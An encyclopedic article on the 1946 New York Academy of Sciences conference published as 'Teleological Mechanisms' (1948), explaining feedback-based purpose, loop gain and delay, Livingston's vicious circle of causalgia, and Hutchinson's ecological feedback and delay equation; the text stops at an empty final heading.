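# "Teleological Mechanisms" (1948): the New York Academy of Sciences conference on purpose and feedback

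## The 1946 conference and the idea it started from

*Teleological Mechanisms* (1948) is an issue of the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* on how machines and living things can have goals. It came out of a conference the Academy held in New York on 21 and 22 October 1946. The social scientist Lawrence K. Frank arranged the meeting and wrote the foreword. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, the surgeon W. K. Livingston and the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch wrote the papers. They covered subjects from nerve injuries to the chemistry of lakes, and all used the idea that goal-seeking is activity in a closed loop that corrects its own errors.

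The title "Teleological Mechanisms" sounded like a contradiction to scientists of the 1940s. Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end), explains a thing or an action by its goal, while a mechanism works by causes that come before their effects. Suppose a woman walks to the baker's to get a loaf of bread. She gets the loaf only after the walk, so if getting it caused the walk, the effect came before the cause. And if the baker has sold out, the supposed cause never happens.

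Physicists had done very well without explaining present events by future ones, and most biologists had followed them. McCulloch agreed, writing in the volume's closing paper, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, that "the future does not operate to alter the present." He thought Aristotle had not made this mistake. He read Aristotle's ends as resembling potential energy, which physicists use in their calculations but which doesn't push anything. Thomas Aquinas later turned the end into a final cause that led up to a God separate from nature, and McCulloch added that this separation left good Christians free to study physics.

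### The 1943 definition of purpose

The conference took its answer from a seven-page paper of three years earlier, which grew out of war work. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were designing a device to aim anti-aircraft guns. Planes now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so the gunner had to fire at where the plane was going to be. Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe mathematically how people steer and aim, because people flew the planes and often pointed the guns. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled that they settled on feedback as an extremely important factor, then asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there were patients who overshoot when trying to pick up a pencil and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there were. The condition, called purpose tremor, often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part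 of the brain involved in movement.

Special apparatus for predicting curved flight turned out not to be justified for anti-aircraft fire, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the paper central to the foundation of the field.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They classified behaviour in successive steps, each dividing only the class that met the previous criterion.

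| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy of its own output | A thrown object is passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may read the act as directed to a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo; a roulette wheel |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal alter the act while it is under way | The same torpedo; a snake striking at a frog |
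| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object acts on an extrapolated position | A cat chasing a mouse; an amoeba following a source |
| First order, second order and so on | How many paths the act requires it to foresee | The cat foresees one; a person stoning a moving target foresees two |

A clock is not purposeful under this scheme, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands do not move toward a particular final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because someone can fire it at random.

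The phrase "may be interpreted" makes the definition of purpose weak. Rosenblueth and his co-authors conceded that the definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", and philosophers soon criticised it for this. Rosenblueth and his co-authors defined teleology much more precisely, keeping the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Feedback is the return of a system's output to its input, so that what the system has done affects what it does next. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, while negative feedback opposes it. In teleological behaviour, the object is steered by the error, which is the gap between its present state and the final one.

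Explaining purpose by feedback requires no cause in the future. A homing torpedo's rudder turns because the torpedo is receiving a signal from the ship and is pointing the wrong way. This explanation holds even if the ship escapes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to require a cause later than its effect. In their view, scientists were right to reject such causes but had rejected purpose along with them. They declined to argue about final causes. Teleology in their sense is compatible with determinism and opposed only to non-teleology.

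Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also described a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their example was a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. The two claims can be reconciled, because the general statement requires only some signal from the goal at some time, and the snake saw the frog before it struck. But a strike that is not corrected on the way is not control by error, and for such acts the definition relies on whether an observer may interpret them as directed at a goal.

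### Feedback, gain and delay

Wiener formed the word "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman, partly because the steering engines of ships were among the earliest and best-developed feedback devices. A steersman can also illustrate how a correcting loop works and how it fails.

He is holding a compass course when a gust turns the bow 10 degrees to the right. At each reading of the compass he turns the ship back by k times the error, where k measures how strongly he corrects. If he acts on the current reading, the rule is

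new error = error − k × error.

With k = 1.2 he corrects too hard, so the bow ends up 2 degrees to the left, then 0.4 to the right, and soon the ship is on course.

Now let him act one reading late. Delay is the time between a change and the loop's response to it, and the rule becomes

new error = error − k × previous error.

At first he does nothing, because the previous reading, taken before the gust, was zero. What happens afterwards depends on k.

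| He acts on | k | Error at successive readings (degrees, right positive) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 1.2 | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08 | Settles |
| Previous reading | 0.5 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 | Dies away |
| Previous reading | 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 | Swings for ever |
| Previous reading | 1.2 | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 | Grows |

With k = 1.2, the prompt steersman returned to course, but the late one swings wider and wider. At the third reading, the bow is already 2 degrees to the left, but he is still responding to the old reading of 10 degrees to the right, so he turns it 12 degrees further left. His correction increases the deviation, which means the feedback is positive at that moment. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light and overshoots by more each time. They compared it with a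 cerebellar patient whose hand shakes harder as the glass nears the mouth.

Gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop, divided by its size at the start. For the prompt steersman a trip takes one reading, and 10 degrees come back as 2, a gain of 0.2. His swings would grow only if k were above 2. The late steersman's trip takes two readings. For the values in the table, each trip multiplies the height of his swings by exactly k, so it halves at 0.5, stays the same at 1 and grows by a fifth at 1.2. McCulloch gave the general rule that feedback regulates only when it opposes a change and its gain is below one. At one the disturbance oscillates, and above one it grows until the system breaks or until the gain, at the larger size, has dropped to one. (The printed text puts the initial disturbance on the top of the ratio, but the rule makes sense only with it on the bottom.)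 Gain usually varies with the frequency of the disturbance, so a loop can be steady against slow changes but oscillate at faster ones.

Two engineers considered gentle correction in the printed discussion of McCulloch's paper. Donald Herr, who worked on control instruments, objected to the speakers' emphasis on stability, since a feedback system adjusted for great stability becomes sluggish and inaccurate. With k = 0.1, for example, the late steersman never starts to swing, but after six corrections he is still 5.6 degrees off course. L. A. MacColl of Bell Telephone Laboratories explained that engineers therefore prefer to reshape the loop instead. A delay that shifts the returning signal by half a cycle makes it reinforce the error it should oppose, and the designer must prevent this at any frequency where the signal also returns at about full strength.

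Two other terms in the volume describe what a loop is for. Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity, such as body temperature, near a constant value. The physiologist Walter Cannon, with whom Rosenblueth had worked, coined the term. A servomechanism is a feedback device whose target value is set by a signal from outside the loop. For example, the steersman becomes part of a servomechanism when the captain calls out a new course.

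### The meetings of 1946

Rosenblueth presented these ideas in New York in 1942, at a Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation meeting on inhibition in the nervous system. McCulloch, Frank, and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead attended. In *The Macy Conferences*, Whitaker (2003) argues that nearly everything later called cybernetics was already present at this meeting, and that what followed mostly spread it. The events of 1946 fit that reading fairly well.

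The foundation held ten small meetings, the Macy conferences, between March 1946 and 1953, with McCulloch as chair. The American Society for Cybernetics gives a chronology in *The Macy Conferences*. At the first meeting, the mathematician John von Neumann described digital computers, the physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described the nervous system, Wiener spoke on self-regulating machines, and Rosenblueth spoke on purposive behaviour. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld then proposed a separate meeting for social scientists. Bateson organised it for September under the title "Teleological Mechanisms in Society", and the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton attended, along with Wiener and von Neumann.

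The second Macy meeting took place in October, on the 17th and 18th according to the encyclopedia article *Macy conferences*. (The article dates the first meeting to 21–22 March, but the cybernetics society gives 8–9 March.) Frank's conference at the Academy opened the following Monday, 21 October. He chose his featured speakers, Wiener, Hutchinson, Livingston and McCulloch, from the people who had just attended the Macy meeting. *Technocratic Optimism, H. T. Odum, and the Partial Transformation of Ecological Metaphor* (Taylor, 1988) calls the Academy conference a Macy conference "open house".

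Frank's foreword made the case to outsiders, and von Bertalanffy (1968) reprinted a condensed version in *General System Theory*. Frank began by explaining that people had long tied purpose to a mysterious, usually supernatural, goal-seeking power, a belief scientists had to reject before they could study events at all. The mechanistic view that replaced it triumphed when physicists showed that large numbers of particles moving at random produce regularity, as in the gas laws. This success guided biologists and physiologists. Frank thought that European languages and habits of analysis reinforced the mechanistic approach, since they almost compel an investigator to separate a thing into parts, look for the potent cause among them, and study two variables at a time. He argued that such methods deal badly with whole organisms and personalities, and he called the attempt to do better "teleological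 mechanisms".

He told his readers that they were living through "one of the major transitions or upheavals in the history of ideas", and predicted that social scientists "will probably make amazing advances" once they learned to think in circular causal processes. Taylor connects this confidence with the war, during which many of the Macy participants had worked under pressure but with generous resources and public recognition.

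Frank's version of the idea is looser than the one he was introducing. He offered it as an escape from "older mechanistic formulations", whereas Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had found purpose in deterministic machines. He also treated feedback, servomechanisms, circular systems and circular processes as names for much the same idea, but they differ. The steersman who corrects late with k = 1.2 is part of a circular process, yet he is losing control of the ship. Anyone who finds a circle of causes in a society or a lake therefore still has to show that the feedback is negative and the gain is below one.

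### The printed volume

The issue fills pages 187 to 278 of volume 50. It contains Frank's foreword (189–196); Wiener's "Time, Communication, and the Nervous System" (197–219); Hutchinson's "Circular Causal Systems in Ecology" (221–246); Livingston's "The Vicious Circle in Causalgia" (247–258), on lasting burning pain after nerve injury; and McCulloch's recapitulation (259–277). A later reprint of the recapitulation adds the name of McCulloch's collaborator Walter Pitts. But *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, 1960) cites the whole issue under five names, without Pitts, and the discussants addressed their remarks to McCulloch alone.

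The audience also heard papers on cultural anthropology and public opinion, but the Academy didn't print them. McCulloch mentioned both without naming the speakers, and noted in a footnote that they were unpublished. These were the fields for which Frank had promised most. Without the two papers, the volume's case for feedback in human societies rests on his foreword and scattered remarks in the other papers.

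Even so, the issue is unusually good evidence of what the group thought in its first year. Umpleby notes in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008) that only the last five Macy conferences produced written proceedings. For the earlier ones, historians have fragments, including a summary of the first three that McCulloch circulated to participants and a 27-page file in his papers, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946). The Academy papers are finished lectures for an open audience, so they record the group's doctrine better than its disagreements.

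The papers appeared two years after the talks, in an issue dated 13 October 1948, the year Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Their title, "Teleological Mechanisms", was already out of date. Wiener and his colleagues had coined the word "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947, and that October the Macy group had dropped "teleological" from the name of its meetings in favour of "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms".

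## Wiener and Livingston on feedback in the nervous system

Wiener's "Time, Communication, and the Nervous System" immediately follows Frank's foreword. A feedback loop can correct an error only if something carries information about the error back to the part that acts. The compass and the steersman's eyes do this on a ship, and nerves do most of it in an animal. So anyone who explains purpose by feedback also needs an account of messages.

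### Messages, time and tremor

Wiener wrote, "The message, to convey information, must represent a choice from among possible messages" (quoted in von Glasersfeld's *Wiener's Insight into Communication*, 1994). His account left out both the meaning of a message and its length. He gave the example of telegraph companies that offered customers a stock of sentimental messages for Christmas and birthdays, each coded as a number from one to a hundred. A nephew who sends his aunt one of these verses makes one choice among a hundred, however long the verse is. If all the greetings are equally likely, this amounts to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 yes-or-no choices. Picking 200 letters of the alphabet at random would amount to about 940.

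Von Glasersfeld read this in 1963, while setting up a research project in computational linguistics. He concluded that wires carry signals rather than meanings, and that only a receiver who already has the code can interpret them. The same goes for nerves. An impulse from the toe is much like an impulse from the ear, and its effect depends on which cells it reaches. In the volume's closing paper, McCulloch and Pitts likewise treated the nerve cell as a telegraphic repeater, which sends out its own signal when the right combination of signals arrives.

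The greeting telegram also illustrates a weak point in the definition, which leaves unclear whether the probabilities are facts about the customers or about what the receiver knows. Suppose nine customers in ten choose greeting number 7. A receiver who knows this learns little from another number 7, but one who doesn't may think all hundred greetings equally likely and so learn more from it. The philosopher Mathieu Triclot argues that the measure Wiener and Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 is an unstable mixture of these two kinds of probability.

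The main advance in the theory of feedback was to distinguish information from energy. A homing torpedo, for example, needs only a faint sound from the ship to control a powerful motor. In a summary he wrote for the last Macy conference, McCulloch said the group had found that what mattered was information about how the action had turned out so far, not the energy returned round the loop.

The paper's title begins with the word "Time", which is also the opening subject of *Cybernetics*. In the book, Wiener observed that a film of the planets run backwards would still obey Newton's laws, but a film of clouds run backwards would look wrong. He then imagined an intelligent being whose time ran opposite to ours. If it drew us a square, we would see the square form out of its remains and vanish as it was drawn. We could explain each step by natural laws and would never suspect a message. Communication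 therefore needs a sender and a receiver who share a direction of time. This fits the 1943 account of purpose, in which information about the error has to arrive before the correction.

*Cybernetics* also describes two patients who show different ways control can fail. One has lost part of his feedback to tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis that destroys the nerve paths that carry information about the position of the legs. His muscles are strong, but he has to watch the ground to walk, and he can't stay upright with his eyes shut. The other has the cerebellar tremor that Rosenblueth had described to Wiener during the war. He still has feedback, but his movements overshoot.

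Clonus, a rhythmic jerking of a muscle, was a case the group could measure. Normally a stretched muscle contracts, which opposes the stretch. McCulloch explained that if inhibitory signals fail, or the gain rises, this reflex becomes regenerative and the muscle contracts again and again. Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener analysed the oscillation quantitatively. It could be a simple sine wave only in the logarithm of the response, because nerve cells respond to signals that arrive together, so the signals' effects multiply instead of adding. Engineers' ordinary equations assume that effects add, so they would fail for clonus unless applied to the logarithm.

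### How strongly to correct

McCulloch's rule that a loop regulates only while its gain is below one is right for some loops and much too strict for others, partly because gain can be measured in different ways. The steersman's gain was the fraction of a deviation left after one trip around the loop. Engineers usually cut the loop, send in a signal at the cut, and divide the size of the returning signal by the size of the original to get the loop gain, K.

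Suppose an open window would cool a room by 10 degrees, and an air conditioner supplies K degrees of warmth for every degree the room is short. Once things are steady,

shortfall = 10 − K × shortfall, so shortfall = 10 / (1 + K).

With K = 1, half the disturbance remains; with K = 9, a tenth; and with K = 99, a hundredth. If K always had to stay below one, no loop could remove even half of a steady disturbance, and human body temperature would vary with the weather far more than it does.

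High gain becomes dangerous when the response is late. In the table, the air conditioner responds to the temperature from one minute earlier. It supplies the full correction at once in the first three rows, but in the last row it moves only a twentieth of the way towards the full correction each minute.

| Response | K | Shortfall at successive minutes (degrees; minus means too warm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
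| At once | 0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | Settles at 6.7 |
| At once | 1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | Swings for ever |
| At once | 9 | 10, −80, 730 | Grows until the machine reaches its limit |
| Gradual | 9 | 10, 5.5, 3.3, 2.1, 1.6 | Settles at 1 |

The swings in the second row take two minutes, so a one-minute delay shifts the corrections by half a cycle, which makes them reinforce the error. In the first three rows the loop has the same gain at every frequency, and McCulloch's limit of one is exactly right.

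The gradual machine has a gain of 9 against a steady draught, but a two-minute swing reverses before the machine has moved much. Its gain at that frequency is only about 0.23, far enough below one to meet the stability condition that MacColl, the Bell engineer, gave. But if the machine moved a fifth of the way each minute, its gain at that frequency would be one, and the room's temperature would swing for ever.

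MacColl explained that an engineer can steady an unstable loop by turning down the amplifier, and he suggested that depressant drugs do something similar by raising the thresholds of nerve cells. Turning down the amplifier also makes the loop respond sluggishly, as gentle steering does, and he thought the biological parallel was obvious.

The alternative is to reshape the loop. Sometimes changing an inertia, a stiffness or a resistance is enough, as with the gradual air conditioner. In other cases the engineer adds more loops, and on this point MacColl referred to Wiener's conference remarks about steering a ship. A steersman who watches how fast the bow is turning, as well as where it points, can ease the rudder before the ship reaches its course.

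McCulloch noted in his later summary that several feedback loops, each stable alone, may be unstable together. A designer can stabilize them by adding up a portion of what each loop returns and subtracting the sum from one or more of them. McCulloch said that Sechenov had found such an arrangement in the central nervous system in 1865 and that Magoun had rediscovered it.

MacColl used a person learning to skate as his living example. The beginner holds much of the body rigid, uses a few slow movements, notices a fall late and then overcorrects. The practised skater notices a fall sooner and makes many small, quick corrections. MacColl inferred that the skater had begun using more feedback loops, though he admitted the case was hard to analyse in detail. Noticing a fall sooner would help even without new loops, because it shortens the delay before the correction.

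Herr, the control engineer, asked what the speakers meant by the opposite of stability. Instability might destroy an organism, or it might carry it to a new stable condition. He thought an organism's surroundings determine how much stability and how much accuracy it needs. But he overstated the trade-off between the two. In the table, the gradual machine with K = 9 is both steadier and more accurate than the prompt one with K = 1. The trade-off holds when an engineer can adjust only the gain, and MacColl's second cure is a way to gain more of one while giving up less of the other.

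F. H. Pike, a physiologist at Columbia University, used breathing to ask how anyone can know that a bodily process is a feedback loop. Extra carbon dioxide in the blood makes an animal breathe more, which counteracts the increase. But some physiologists held that the brain's breathing centre ran automatically, without incoming signals. Pike said breathing could count as feedback only if someone showed that signals from the breathing muscles were probably necessary. He reported that alligators died promptly when he cut the sensory roots of the nerves in the chest.

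The alligators show that an animal needs those signals to breathe well enough to live, but not where the rhythm of breathing comes from. Physiologists have since recorded a breathing rhythm in isolated slices of brainstem, so feedback adjusts the rhythm but doesn't have to create it. Continuing activity in the nervous system is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a closed loop.

### Livingston's vicious circle

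Pike's question applies more strongly to pain that continues after an injury should have healed. During the American Civil War, the physician Silas Weir Mitchell worked at a 400-bed army hospital in Philadelphia, where he treated soldiers wounded at Gettysburg. According to Hektoen International (2022), he used the word "causalgia", at Robley Dunglison's suggestion, for the intractable pain that can follow partial injury to a nerve.

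Before he spoke at the Academy, W. K. Livingston had explained in his book *Pain Mechanisms* (1943) how an injury can set off a cycle of pain. Impulses from the injury disturb cells in the spinal cord. These cells drive nerves that tighten muscles and narrow blood vessels. The resulting changes in the tissues set off more pain impulses, so the feedback is positive.

A circle of this kind doesn't necessarily sustain itself. If each trip returns half the signal, a steady irritation of strength 1 builds up to activity of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. If each trip returns nine tenths, the activity builds up to 10. In both cases the activity dies away once the irritation stops. The pain can persist without its cause only if the gain, the fraction of the signal returned on each trip, reaches one. It can hold steady only if the gain then levels off at one as the activity grows.

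Livingston also had to explain why some patients' pain continued after a surgeon had blocked or removed the injured part. According to McCulloch's summary of "The Vicious Circle in Causalgia", Livingston suggested that injury first makes a circuit in the periphery regenerative, and that this circuit sends streams of impulses, felt as burning, along small sensory fibres. A closed chain of cells within the central nervous system might then go on reverberating by itself, so removing the injured part would come too late to stop the pain.

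The second circuit was plausible in 1946. The physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó had shown that activity in closed chains of nerve cells keeps the eyes flicking (nystagmus) long after the stimulus ends, though a mechanism that explains eye movements may not explain months of pain. McCulloch said that many kinds of treatment for causalgia had supplied further evidence. He compared these results with operations in Lyon on patients who heard voices while their mouths and tongues moved. Removing the brain area for facial sensation had stopped the hallucinations for 18 months at last report. McCulloch thought the surgeon had broken a reverberating circuit. But the operation would have worked equally well if cells in that area were simply overactive, without any circuit.

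Livingston had reported in his book that an injection of local anaesthetic sometimes relieved pain for much longer than the drug could last. Of the clinical observations, this one best fitted the idea of a circle. Breaking the circle would explain the lasting relief, since activity that has died out has nothing to restart it. Others hoped the method would be useful in practice. According to *Pain*, a history of the treatment, anaesthetists after 1938 expected their trainees to learn to treat pain with injections at its source, and E. A. Rovenstine taught generations of students to do so at Bellevue Hospital in New York.

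Most nerve injuries don't lead to causalgia, and any theory has to allow for this. In *Pain and Related Phenomena, Including Causalgia*, White and Selverstone followed up a series of patients with nerve injuries and found that true causalgia was rare. This is consistent with Livingston's circle, because the gain might reach one in only a few patients. But without a measurement of the gain, the theory would be equally consistent with causalgia being common.

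### Gate control and nerve blocks

*Mathematical and Computational Models for Pain* describes two long-standing groups of pain theories. Specificity theorists held that pain has its own receptors and pathways, while pattern theorists held that the brain decodes pain from the timing and spread of impulses in nerves that also carry other sensations. In 1965 the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall drew on both in their gate control theory. They credited Livingston with the first specific proposal for how central nerve cells could produce the pain of such conditions.

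Their gate is in the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord where sensory fibres arrive. Activity in large fibres, which carry touch, strengthens inhibition there and reduces the signal passed to the brain. Activity in small fibres weakens the inhibition, and the brain can also send signals down to adjust it. An injury that destroys more large fibres than small ones leaves the gate too far open, so ordinary input may hurt even without impulses circulating in a loop. Unlike the vicious circle, the theory also explains why a badly wounded person may feel little pain.

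*A Literature Review*, on the mechanisms and treatment of neuropathic pain, calls gate control overly simplified and the origin of such pain uncertain, but it describes the spinal control of pain as negative feedback. On this view, lasting pain may come from the failure of a loop that normally suppresses pain, much as clonus may follow when inhibition fails.

Bogduk (2001) gave an argument against explaining the pain by higher gain alone. Many patients with these conditions feel pain when stroked with a brush. If the fibres that carry touch now cause pain, a lower threshold in the pain pathway can't fully explain it. Touch fibres must have gained access to that pathway, either through new connections or old ones that had been suppressed.

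A change in the connections between nerve cells could also make pain last without any circulating activity. In the volume's closing paper, McCulloch distinguished active memory, maintained by impulses circulating in a closed chain, from passive memory, a lasting change in the structure of nerve cells produced by use. Livingston attributed lasting pain to the active kind. Physiologists have since found that intense input from an injury can strengthen connections in the spinal cord for long periods, which is closer to the passive kind.

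Nerve blocks can help distinguish these explanations. A signal takes at most a few seconds to travel round a nerve circuit, while a local anaesthetic works for hours. If the pain comes from a circuit that runs through the blocked nerve and sustains itself without further irritation, one block should end the pain permanently. If the circuit lies wholly inside the spinal cord or brain, blocking the nerve should make no difference. Neither kind of circuit explains pain that stops during the block and returns afterwards.

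Simon Haroutounian and colleagues injected local anaesthetic around the relevant nerve in 14 patients with nerve pain, and the spontaneous pain stopped in all of them (*Primary Afferent Input Critical for Maintaining Spontaneous Pain in Peripheral Neuropathy*, 2014). These patients' pain depended on signals still arriving from the periphery, whereas Livingston's central circuit was supposed to sustain pain without them. The result is compatible with a vicious circle that a damaged nerve keeps restarting, or with altered connections that need input before they cause pain. A study of 14 patients also can't rule out a self-sustaining central circuit in other people.

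Lasting cures have been harder to establish. In *Local Anaesthetic Sympathetic Blockade for Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* (2016), Neil O'Connell and colleagues reviewed trials of nerve blocks for this syndrome, a diagnosis that now includes causalgia. The doctor numbs the nerves that control blood vessels, and these nerves were part of Livingston's circle. The reviewers found too little good evidence for a firm conclusion, and the limited data did not suggest that the blocks reduced pain.

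The neurologist José Ochoa objected that doctors group together patients labelled with causalgia and similar terms, when these patients may have any of several bodily or psychological illnesses, or may be malingering. If he is right, a trial's average result could hide a few patients for whom Livingston's explanation is correct.

Livingston's broader approach has lasted better than his circuit. *A 5000-year overview of the history of pain through ancient civilizations* credits him with helping to establish that pain involves higher-level cognitive systems. Some doctors who treat pain by injection still accept his circuit. *Long-term results of therapeutic local anesthesia (neural therapy)*, a study of 280 patients whose chronic pain had not responded to other treatment, explains the method by positive feedback among the spinal cord, muscles and sympathetic nerves.

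## Hutchinson on feedback in lakes, air and animal populations

In "Circular Causal Systems in Ecology", Hutchinson, who worked at Yale, argued that lakes, the air and animal populations correct themselves. A lake has no goal of staying as it is, and it has no nerves to carry information around the feedback loop, as nerves do in the cases Wiener and Livingston described.

According to Taylor, Hutchinson began by proposing that groups of organisms live within circular causal paths that are "self-correcting within limits". Beyond those limits, the system oscillates violently until one of its members dies out, and a new system forms without it. For example, the predators in a pond might eat nearly all their prey, starve, and then recover along with the prey. If these swings become wide enough, the predators die out and the pond becomes a different system. Hutchinson inferred that natural systems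 must have ways to damp their oscillations, or they would not have lasted.

Many ecologists of the time compared a community of species to an organism, and Alfred Emerson thought natural selection improved the whole community much as it improves a body. Hutchinson's argument didn't require this kind of selection, because unstable systems turn into something else. It also applies to systems with no living parts. But a system can persist without correcting itself if little disturbs it or if it changes too slowly for anyone to notice. An ecologist who finds a steady lake therefore still has to show that feedback keeps it steady.

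### Carbon and phosphorus

In a 1940 textbook review, Hutchinson had written that if a community is an organism, "it should be possible to study its metabolism." He did this in the chemical half of the paper by drawing up budgets, which list how much of a substance each part of a system holds and how much moves between the parts.

Hutchinson's carbon budget covered the whole world. By modern estimates, the air of the 1940s held about 660 billion tonnes of carbon. Land plants and soils held several times as much, and the ocean more than fifty times as much. Land plants took in over 100 billion tonnes a year, and respiration and decay returned nearly all of it. Industry released less than 1.5 billion tonnes a year.

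One of Hutchinson's examples of self-correction was purely physical. When carbon dioxide builds up in the air, more of it dissolves in the sea, which opposes the increase. The correction is weak at first, because a 10 per cent rise in the gas in the air raises the carbon dissolved in surface water by only about 1 per cent. It is also slow, because surface water takes centuries to mix with the deep ocean.

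His other budget was for phosphorus in lakes. Phosphorus is often the nutrient that algae run out of first. As they use it up, their growth slows, so the feedback is negative. Dead algae carry phosphorus down to the mud, and decay returns some of it to the water. In June 1946, four months before the conference, Hutchinson and Vaughan Bowen had put radioactive phosphorus into the surface of Linsley Pond in Connecticut and traced it into deeper water.

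The feedback in a lake can also be positive. If decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom, iron in the mud releases the phosphorus it was holding. More algae then grow, and their decay uses up still more oxygen. So a lake may absorb a small extra load of phosphorus but turn permanently green after a larger one, which fits Hutchinson's phrase "within limits".

### The rise in carbon dioxide

In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued that industry was adding carbon dioxide to the air and already warming the climate. He compared measurements from about 1900 with others from about 1935 and found an increase. Most scientists found his argument implausible.

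Hutchinson accepted that carbon dioxide had increased near the ground in Europe and eastern North America, but he doubted that industry was the cause. He thought "changes in the biological mechanisms of the cycle" far more likely. He wrote that the spread of North Atlantic technological cultures had quite probably acted "to decrease the photosynthetic efficiency of the land surfaces of the earth." This passage continues onto page 228, which falls within the Academy paper, although the climate history site All Our Yesterdays, which quotes it, places it at a 1948 symposium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

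His explanation was reasonable given the size of the flows. If land plants took in just 1 or 2 per cent less carbon while decay continued as before, the air would gain as much carbon as it did from all the world's industry. Hutchinson returned to the question in 1954, this time stressing the decay of soils after people cleared forests. A history by the American Institute of Physics credits him as the first to notice, in 1954, that deforestation might alter the atmosphere's carbon dioxide, though in the Academy paper he had already blamed changes to the land. He didn't see a danger, and expected the land to return to a "self-regulating" equilibrium once people had finished turning forests into farmland.

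Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, could be used to test the two explanations. It decays over thousands of years, so coal and oil contain none, while plants and fresh soil contain plenty. Extra carbon from forests should therefore hardly change the proportion of carbon-14 in the air, while carbon from fuel should lower it. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess reported that recent wood contained slightly less carbon-14 than wood from the previous century, so carbon from fuel was reaching the air, as Callendar had said. Measurements of air trapped in polar ice have since confirmed that Callendar's carbon dioxide figures were close to correct.

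Hutchinson was right that the land mattered. Revelle and Munk, in *The Carbon Dioxide Cycle and the Biosphere*, attributed two thirds of the carbon dioxide people had added since the industrial revolution to fossil fuels and one third to clearing land. Later reconstructions suggest that land clearing was the larger source until about 1950, so it probably still was when Hutchinson spoke. By the mid-2020s, however, fossil fuels released about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and changes in land use about 4 billion. The self-regulation he expected has slowed the rise of carbon dioxide in the air but not stopped it. The concentration rose from roughly 310 parts per million in the 1940s to 423 in 2023.

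### Animal numbers and delay

Hutchinson based the other half of the paper on equations and referred to few observations. He started from the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had proposed in the 1830s:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here N is the number of animals, t is time and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The growth rate r is how fast the population grows per animal without crowding, and the carrying capacity K is the number of animals the habitat can support. A small population grows almost exponentially, then slows as it nears K. The feedback is negative and immediate, so a population that starts below K never overshoots it.

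Animals take time to respond to crowding. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains Hutchinson's reasoning with the water flea *Daphnia*. The number of eggs a female produces depends on how much food is available while the eggs are forming. By the time they hatch, other females have released their own young, and the water is more crowded than when she was feeding. Wangersky and Cunningham, in *Time Lag in Population Models*, later argued similarly that equations in which populations adjust instantly describe situations very far from those in nature.

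In modern symbols, the equation now named after Hutchinson is

dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t − τ)/K].

The delay is τ (tau), and N(t − τ) is the number of animals a time τ ago. Growth stops only when this earlier number reaches K, so the population keeps growing for a time τ after it passes K.

Suppose hunters have long kept a herd at 500 animals in a habitat that can support 1,000, and then they stop hunting. The table shows what the equation gives for a growth rate of 0.5 a year.

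| τ (years) | rτ | First peak | First trough | Second peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None | None | Rises smoothly towards 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,217 in year 5 | 898 in year 9 | 1,048 in year 14 | Swings die away |
| 4 | 2 | 2,000 in year 7 | 243 in year 14 | 2,580 in year 23 | Swings grow into a lasting cycle |

With the four-year delay, the swings widen until the herd is about forty times as large at its peak as at its trough. After that they repeat.

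Which of these happens depends only on the product rτ. Kakutani and Markus proved in 1958 that the population swings around K if rτ is above 1/e, or about 0.37. For this herd, a delay of nine months is enough. The swings last for ever if rτ is above π/2, or about 1.57.

The number π/2 comes from looking at small swings. Let n be the gap between N and K. When n is small, the equation is approximately

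dn/dt = −r × n(t − τ).

If n follows a steady swing, n = sin ωt, where ω (omega) measures how fast it repeats, the left side becomes ω cos ωt and the right side becomes −r sin(ωt − ωτ). They match if ω = r and ωτ = π/2, so rτ = π/2. One full swing then takes four times as long as the delay. The delay makes the correction a quarter of a cycle late, and the numbers lag by another quarter because births and deaths take time to change the total. The two lags add up to half a cycle, the shift MacColl warned engineers about.

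Longer delays produce the kind of drastic swing that Hutchinson's general claim was about. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Hutchinson equation* gives approximate formulas for the cycle's peak and trough. With a delay of six years (rτ = 3), the herd would peak at about 7,600 and fall to about 0.002 of an animal. The population in the equation never reaches zero, but a real herd would have died out.

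### Wright's conjecture

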